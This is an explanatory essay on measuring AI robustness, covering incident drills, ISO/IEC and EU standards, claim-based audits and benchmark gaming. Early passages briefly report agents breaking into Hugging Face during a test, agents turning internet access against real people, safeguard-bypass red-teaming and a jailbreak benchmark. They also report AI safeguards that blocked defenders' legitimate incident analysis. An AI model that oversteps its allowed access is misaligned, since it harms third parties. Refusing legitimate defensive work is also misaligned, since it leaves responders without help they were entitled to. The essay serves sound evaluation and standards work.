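
Two cars with the same sign reader could recover very differently from a camera failure, because recovery depends on the monitoring, the fallback and the driver, which a test of the sign reader alone does not cover.

The same is true of chatbots. In OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, testers eventually needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and they triggered many warnings while developing those techniques. The Institute concluded that a real attacker would probably lose their account before succeeding. The number of warnings before the first success would be a useful measure of detection, but OpenAI does not report it. Measuring it requires testing the model with its monitoring and account bans in place.

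Recovery can also depend on other companies' products. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to a commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with other AI models, but those models' safeguards blocked them, so they ran an open model on their own computers instead. If this account is right, safeguards that do well in a jailbreak test can slow the response to an attack.

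Real incidents are also too rare to give precise averages. Suppose a developer has repaired five bypasses, in 1, 1, 2, 14 and 30 days. If these are independent examples of the same process, the chance that all five fall on the same side of the true median is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 6.25\%$$

With about 94% confidence, the developer can therefore say only that the median repair time is between 1 and 30 days. Waiting for more incidents may not help much, because the model, the filters and the staff will have changed by then.

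Undetected bypasses also bias the average detection time. A company with poor monitoring may notice only the most obvious attacks, and notice them quickly. Its average could be shorter than that of a more careful company that also finds subtle attacks after several months.

Drills can reduce both problems. A developer could plant 20 known attacks in its live traffic without warning the response team, then record how many the team detects and how long each repair takes. The results would then include the attacks the team missed. But a drill can include only attacks that someone has thought of. AISI, for example, had not expected its agents to use their internet access against real people.

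## Can standards and audits make the measurements comparable?

Two developers could both plant attacks in their own traffic and time their repairs, but their published figures would not be comparable if one started timing when the attack began and the other when an employee read the alert. Standards bodies try to settle how such measurements are made in advance. If they manage this for robustness, a buyer or a regulator could hold two products to the same rules.

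### Five things to agree on

A standard can fix the vocabulary, the test procedure, the way testers report results, the metric or the pass mark.

| Part | Agreement for the sign reader | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | All makers mean the same thing by "robust to snow" | Different fields already use the words differently |
| Test procedure | All makers set a goal, plan the test, run it and analyse it in the same order | A general procedure leaves many choices open |
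| Reporting | All makers disclose the model version and where the photographs came from | Companies want to keep some details private |
| Metric | All makers report the fall in accuracy between clean and snowy signs | Different uses need different metrics |
| Pass mark | All makers accept a fall of at most two percentage points | Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable |

Agreement tends to get harder further down the table. A company gives up little by using the same words or following the same steps as its rivals. A common pass mark makes sense only once companies share a metric, and someone must also decide how many misread stop signs the public should tolerate.

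The vocabulary is also unsettled. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) defines *stability* as giving an unchanged output when the input changes in specified ways. A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), defines it as how far the output may change, in a controlled way, when the input varies. Suppose snow lowers the sign reader's confidence in "stop" from 99% to 90%, and its maker allows a drop of up to 15 points. The program is stable by AESIA's definition, but it is stable by the draft's definition only if "output" means the label without the confidence.

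Reporting may be the most promising place to start, because testers can use the same form without running the same test. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a form with 27 questions, covering who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how the scoring works, and what might make the results unreliable. Readers of two completed forms may learn that the two "robustness" scores have nothing in common, which is better than comparing them by mistake.

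In the summer of 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 people who work with AI to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. About 83% agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, compared with 77% for shared terminology. But 11% disagreed with standardising metrics, the highest share for any of the 43 requirements. The researchers also didn't ask the harder question of which metrics to standardise.

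### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks, so it doesn't cover other kinds of AI. It has three parts:

| Part | Subject | Status | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical report, published in March 2021 | Nearly everything, since it sets no requirements |
| 2 | Formal methods | International standard, published in 2023 | The property to prove and the domain |
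| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft for comment, dated December 2025 | The perturbations, data, metric and threshold |

Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) sorts methods into three groups. *Statistical* methods produce a repeatable number from a dataset, such as the share of snowy signs that a program mislabels. *Formal* methods prove that a property holds across a stated domain. *Empirical* methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, such as a winter of test drives that engineers then assess. Another team might not get the same result from an empirical test. According to this overview, no existing method directly assesses robustness as a whole, so evaluators must combine "several partial indicators".

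The draft of part 3 is more demanding. It requires developers to test each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as a tilted sign in the snow. If a developer moves a network to new hardware that rounds numbers differently, the draft recommends checking that the network still meets its thresholds. The operator must keep collecting data from real use and retest against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

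The draft describes five ways to measure robustness:

- the fall in performance between normal and difficult conditions
- the share of targeted tests that a system fails, such as whether swapping two letters in a text changes the result
- the estimated probability that a system violates a stated property
- an estimate of the smallest change that alters a decision
- the curvature of the network's outputs, where a simpler shape supposedly means more robustness

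The fourth method estimates a Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does. The draft recommends using the fourth and fifth methods only to compare models, never as absolute measures. This is sensible but may not go far enough, because the comparison will also be wrong if gradient masking affects one of the models, as in Goodfellow's staircase example.

Some of the other advice is weak. The draft suggests that a network is more robust if its outputs have low *entropy*, which means that it is confident in its answers. But a sign reader that answers "stop" to every photograph with 100% confidence has zero entropy, and it misreads every other sign. The single short paragraph on deliberate attacks recommends measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and names a few attack methods, but doesn't require attacks adapted to the system. A developer could therefore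 comply by using an attack that gradient masking defeats.

The draft lets its users choose the threshold for robustness, but they must set it before the assessment and justify it in their documentation, based on the task, the use and existing good practice. Under the first method, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. Suppose two sign readers each lose eight points of accuracy in snow. If one maker chose a threshold of ten points and the other chose five, only the first can call its product robust under the standard. Buyers can't tell from the word "robust" alone that the thresholds were different, but they can if they read both justifications.

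### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Testers would call much of this resilience robustness, so the Act adds to the confusion over the two words.

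The article requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with others such as metrology (measurement) authorities, but it contains no metric or threshold. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaks the rules may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers left the details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These are voluntary, but Tamponi and colleagues explain that if a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the law. The main one for robustness will be prEN 18229-2, a draft standard on accuracy and robustness. The standards bodies accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, but AESIA still listed prEN 18229-2 as under development in December 2025.

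The EU has since postponed the duties. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. This gives the standards bodies more time, but a company that plans to sell a hiring tool in December 2027 has to design and test it well before then, possibly without a finished standard.

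### The case for context-sensitive standards

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard can solve the problem. They argue that the perturbations that matter, and how to test for them, depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. A standard for every kind of AI cannot address these specifics, so providers end up making arbitrary choices.

Two published studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured the change in AUROC, a common score for how well a classifier separates diseased from healthy cases, but a fall in AUROC under attack can't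 be compared with a fall in a new population.

This comparison shows that researchers test similar systems in different ways, but not that they should. A cancer detector also has to handle images from new hospitals, so it needs to be tested on them too. It is less clear that it needs the test for deliberate tampering, which CSET considers typically less of a concern in medical imaging. A good standard might therefore make the two studies more alike.

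Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards for principles and vocabulary and adding standards for particular domains. Each domain would have a list of known perturbations, with their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also run a public repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, where providers could suggest new methods and share their experience. The Commission's request already allows for some of this, because it calls for at least a range of technical options and advice on choosing between them.

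The proposal would help people compare two cancer detectors, but a cancer detector and a hiring tool would still have scores on different scales. This matters little, since nobody has to choose between those two. Who controls the repository is a bigger problem. Providers know the most about their systems, but they also benefit if easy tests become recommended practice, so someone independent would have to review their suggestions.

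### What Spain tells providers to do meanwhile

AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, shows how much a provider has to decide without a finished standard. It uses nearly the same six steps as the first part of the ISO/IEC series: set goals and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider returns to an earlier step. An annex lists possible metrics, but the provider must choose those that best suit the system's purpose and risks.

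One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false reports. The most serious error is labelling a true report as false, because the authorities might then mishandle it. To check that small changes in wording don't alter the result, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and compares the system's answers before and after.

This test is clear and repeatable, but it has two weaknesses. It changes ten words in a 200-word report, and if one of them is "not" or the name of the stolen item, the correct label could change too, so a different label wouldn't always be an error. The changes are also random, whereas someone filing a false report can choose words that make it look true. The test measures average-case robustness to odd wording, and a provider who reported it as resistance to deception would overstate the result.

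In the other example, about employee promotions, the design team sets the thresholds itself. The guide also lets the team choose some of them during development rather than in advance. This is reasonable for tuning a system, but a team that sets its pass mark after seeing the final results can pass any system. The ISO/IEC draft is stricter because it requires a threshold before the assessment begins.

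### Shared tests for language models

NIST's *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released as a draft in January 2026, gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Another NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates two quantities that a score can estimate: accuracy on the exact questions in the test, and accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test is supposed to represent.

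The margin of error depends on whether a score describes only the questions tested or a larger set they were drawn from. Suppose a chatbot always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. It will score 80% every time the test is repeated, so its accuracy on those questions is certain. But if the 100 questions are a random sample of a much larger set, the 95% margin of error for that set is about eight points either way. Using the same data, one tester could correctly report "80%, plus or minus 0" for the 100 questions, and another could correctly report "80%, plus or minus 8" for the larger set.

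The industry consortium MLCommons has gone further and proposed a common metric for jailbreaks. Its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark measures how safely a model responds to hazardous requests, first on their own and then with a jailbreak added. The *resilience gap* is the difference:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safety score without attack} - \text{safety score under attack}$$

In version 0.5, from October 2025, the gap averaged about 20 percentage points across 39 text models. Despite its name, the gap measures robustness.

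Like other scores that subtract one result from another, the gap can make a less safe model look better. If model A's share of safe answers falls from 95% to 75% under attack and model B's falls from 60% to 50%, B has the smaller gap but gives more unsafe answers in both conditions. A buyer therefore needs both scores as well as the gap. The benchmark, like other fixed tests, can also overstate the safety of a model that was trained on similar attacks. AILuminate scores whole models, unlike the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates individual jailbreaks.

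### Auditing a claim instead of awarding a score

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by starting with a specific claim and checking whether the evidence supports it. This produces a judgement about that claim, with its limits, and the auditor doesn't have to reduce the system to a number. A model such as BSIMM instead examines how a company works, rather than whether a particular product meets a stated requirement.

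Owotogbe and colleagues set out to establish what such an audit needs. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and recorded every passage that bore on auditing. They then merged similar points into 43 *meta-requirements*, which state what any method of robustness auditing should cover without prescribing a particular test. For example, an audit should:

- state the claim, the parts of the system it covers, the conditions to test and any exclusions
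- check that the data cover the people and conditions in the claim
- disclose what the auditor could inspect, and how any restrictions limit the conclusion
- disclose who chose and paid the auditor
- say which later changes will require a new assessment

Some auditors have only black-box access, while others can inspect the model or read the developer's code, documents and internal test results. An auditor with only black-box access might find that a system works well on 1,000 inputs but have no way to learn that the developer trained it on those inputs.

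Owotogbe and colleagues then ran their survey, in which 81% of the ratings expressed agreement and every requirement got at least 72%. Respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services from other companies. Many AI products run on another company's model, which can change without the auditor's knowledge. The auditor should identify such dependencies and explain how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

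The survey is only modest evidence that the list is right. Of 1,720 people invited, 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers counted, about 57% were aged 18 to 24, and two-fifths had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. It is also easy to agree that an audit "should" check data quality when agreeing has no consequences. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit to see whether it catches faults that other audits miss.

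Some respondents worried that the full list would burden low-risk systems. One also objected to mixing auditing with engineering, because an auditor has to judge whether a safeguard works, not just whether it exists. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards bodies set common rules on how to support a claim, without requiring everyone to use the same test, metric or threshold. That would standardise the upper rows of the table and leave the lower ones to each domain.

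### One claim from start to finish

An invented example shows how this might work. The maker of the sign reader makes the following claim:

> Version 4.2, using our standard camera, correctly labels at least 95% of stop signs in daylight when snow covers up to 30% of the sign's face.

The claim leaves out night driving, stickers and all other signs. It also covers only the camera and the model, so it gives no assurance that the car will brake.

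Before seeing any results, the auditor and the maker agree that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 95% accuracy. The auditor obtains photographs of 2,000 different signs, taken at random in the countries where the maker sells the car, and checks that none was in the training data. Taking 20 photographs each of 100 signs would give much less information. The auditor runs the test on the car's own computer, in case its arithmetic differs from the laboratory computer's.

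The program mislabels 60 of the 2,000 photographs. Its accuracy is 97%, with an interval from about 96% to 98%, so the claim seems to hold. But most of the photographs show only a little snow, and the auditor also looks at the results by snow cover:

| Snow cover | Photographs | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 1,600 | 20 | 98.75% |
| 20% to 30% | 400 | 40 | 90% |
| All | 2,000 | 60 | 97% |

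The claim turns out to be ambiguous. It is true on average across the whole range, but a driver could reasonably take it to mean that the program is 95% accurate even at 30% cover. The auditor therefore supports a narrower claim, for snow cover up to 20%. (Changing a claim after seeing the data can be a way to cheat, so a careful auditor would confirm the new one on fresh photographs.)

The report then lists the conditions for withdrawing the claim. The maker must suspend it and ask for a new assessment if it retrains the model, if the camera supplier changes the lens or the software, or if a country introduces a new stop sign design. Repainting the car wouldn't require a new assessment because it changes nothing relevant.

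The maker also has to watch for unannounced changes. Suppose it checks 500 random photographs each winter month and suspends the claim if it finds 15 or more errors. If the error rate is still 1.25%, the check will raise a false alarm in about 0.2% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check will catch it about 99% of the time. A maker that wanted earlier warnings could lower the threshold to 12 and accept more false alarms.

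A second maker could publish a claim in the same form, with the same snow range and confidence rule. A buyer could then compare how the two products handle snow, even if no standard ever sets a pass mark for it. If the second maker's claim instead covers snow up to 10%, the buyer will at least see that the ranges differ.

### When developers optimise for the test

The more people rely on a common test, the stronger the incentive to do well on that particular test. A developer could train a model on the published questions or keep whichever version happens to score best, and either can distort the result even if no one acts dishonestly.

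Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 85% on average, by luck. In practice, the versions would share many errors, so the gain would probably be smaller. Both AESIA's six steps and the ISO/IEC workflow allow repeated attempts until a system reaches its goal, so the final decision should use data not used in earlier attempts. AESIA's promotion example includes recording every experiment, which would let an auditor count the attempts.

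Test designers can make this harder by hiding the questions or replacing them, but Bordes and colleagues point out that both remedies make results harder to compare or check:

| Type of test | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | Anyone can repeat it, and scores from different years are comparable | Developers can train on it |
| Secret and fixed | Developers can't train on it directly | Outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the test |
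| Regularly refreshed | Old questions lose their value to developers | A change in scores may only mean that the questions changed |

The questions may not stay secret either. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions to those servers, where the developer could record them. The tester could ask the developer to promise not to keep them, run the test from an ordinary-looking account, or use each question only once.

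When a test's questions change each year, scores from different years aren't directly comparable, but the tester can link them by running the same reference model on both sets. Suppose the reference model scores 70% on last year's questions and 60% on this year's, while a new model scores 65% on this year's. The new model's score is lower than the reference model's score from last year, but five points higher than its score on the same questions. The comparison is still approximate, because the new questions might suit one model better than the other.

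The right balance depends on how the result will be used. Researchers who want to study progress over a decade may prefer a public, fixed test and accept some gaming. Gaming is a bigger problem for a regulator who decides which products a company may sell. The regulator could publish the procedure, the rules for drawing questions and a set of examples, then draw new questions for each official test. Companies would know what their products had to do without knowing the exact questions. They could still train for the published rules, but if those rules describe real use well, this would mostly make the product better.
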